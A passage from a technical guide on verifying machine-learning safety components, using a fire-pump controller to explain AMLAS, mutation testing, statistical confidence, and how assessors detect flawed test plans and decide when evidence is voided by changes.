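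The fifth stage has separate claims for the test results, the test data, the test platform and the independence of the verification. The failure-free days are test results. The rejected mutants support the claim that the test data are good enough, which is where a mutation result is most useful in the argument. B's short fires undermine the claim that the test platform represents real operation.

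Paterson and colleagues expect verification data to contain more than the usual share of difficult cases. The 1,000 difficult nights fit that description.

AMLAS was designed mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to controllers that learn by trial and error. In this version, an independent team writes a verification plan that the developers cannot see during development.

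They demonstrate this on a simulated delivery vehicle, which has to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. It succeeded in 60.2% of the developers' 1,000 trials and 60.8% of the verification team's 500 random ones. When the team ran another 250 trials that started close to an obstacle, success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose from 15.5 steps to 23.5. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to the data stage and revising the plans.

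The hidden trials were useful, but the example also shows why a plan should state the confidence required. The developers' 60.2% supports a claim of only about 58% with 95% confidence. But a vehicle with a true success rate of 60% would score 57.6% or lower in about a quarter of such 250-trial tests. The measurement should also match the requirement, since an average of 15.5 steps does not show that every mission stayed below 20.

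### How a plan goes wrong

| Problem | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The mutation operators are too easy | A few ordinary days expose nearly as many mutants as the full tests | Compare the results with those of a deliberately weak set of tests |
| The applicant dismisses survivors as equivalent | The score rises although the tests kill no more mutants | Run a random sample of the dismissed mutants on new nights, including fires |
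| The applicant adds test runs until every difference is significant | The p-values are tiny and so are the differences | Recalculate with the planned number of runs and compare the difference with the harmful level |
| The developers tune the tests to the mutants | The tests reject the submitted mutants but accept new ones | Train new mutants, including some with a mistake the developers did not expect |
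| The applicant sets thresholds after seeing the results | The pass marks lie just below the results, or the plan has no reliable date | Compare the results with the copy of the plan deposited before testing |

A sample of 29 dismissed mutants is a reasonable start. If none is harmful, the assessor can be 95% confident that at most 10% of all dismissed mutants are.

Repeating a whole test can also produce a good result by chance. A switch that just misses the 99% requirement has about a 5% chance of passing one test. Over ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once is about 40%. The applicant should therefore report every attempt, including abandoned ones, and repeat a failed test only after finding and correcting a cause. If the applicant wants a second attempt without a correction, the plan has to include it from the start and allow for it in the calculation.

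### What the assessor should keep and repeat

Before testing begins, the assessor should hold a dated copy of the plan and a set of difficult nights that the developers have not seen. Once the applicant has fixed the network's weights, the assessor chooses the random seeds for the 250,000 days so that the applicant cannot select a favourable sample.

The National Academies recommend that the verification team be separate from the development team and collect its own data. They also suggest having several teams write requirements independently, since good agreement between them is a sign that the requirements are valid. For the pump, two engineers could separately list the limits that matter during a fire. If only one includes the number of pump starts, the other's list is incomplete.

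The applicant should keep the raw recordings and every trained instance, including the rejected ones. Adelard recommends configuration control (a record of exact versions) for everything that may affect the system's behaviour, including the training and test data, the algorithm, the training process and the final model.

Repeating the full plan would take the assessor another 1,100 computer-days, but a few smaller checks can reveal a lot:

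- Recalculate every count from the raw recordings.
- Repeat some of the simulated days with the same seeds and compare the results.
- Inject a few faults into the real hardware, where this is safe.
- Train ten new mutants with one of the planned mistakes, using new seeds.

If the tests really reject 90% of such mutants, they will accept four or more out of ten only about 1% of the time. Four accepted mutants would therefore be a good reason to repeat the whole row.

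### Which changes void which evidence

| Change | Failure-free days | Coverage of the switch | Harmful and healthy controllers | Undecided mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new records | Void | Void, because the new network may keep less water in the tank | Check with a new sample | Keep the requirements, but look for new kinds of behaviour |
| New level sensor | Void unless the readings are equivalent | Void for stuck and drifting readings | Repeat if the readings differ | Still valid if the readings are equivalent |
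| Supplying a new housing estate | Void | Void | Void | Void |

The worst-case overflow test remains valid after all three changes, as long as the trip, tank and pump stay the same and the lowest demand does not fall. This is a practical advantage of protection that does not depend on the network's behaviour.

After retraining, the table requires less than Adelard does, which calls for repeating every justification activity after any change that could affect the AI's behaviour. Using only a new sample of mutants is defensible if the training process and tests have stayed the same, because this evidence describes the tests, not the particular network. If the sample gives a different result, the applicant has to repeat the full measurement.

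Moving the same network to a different computer can also matter. Paterson and colleagues describe a case where a smaller computer stores the weights less precisely, and recommend repeating the verification on that hardware. For the pump, the applicant would also have to repeat the fault injections into the weights, because a flipped bit can have a different effect in another number format.

Adelard recommends considering, during development, how much effort such repetition will take. At 1,100 computer-days per update, retraining the pump's network once a year may be reasonable, but retraining it weekly would not be.

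Operating conditions can also change even if the software doesn't. AMLAS includes a log of deployment assumptions to help operators notice this. For the pump, one entry would be that fires occur on no more than one day in 387. If that is true, the chance of four or more fire days in a year is less than 2%. The plan could therefore require the operator to review the evidence after the fourth, even if the tank never ran low.
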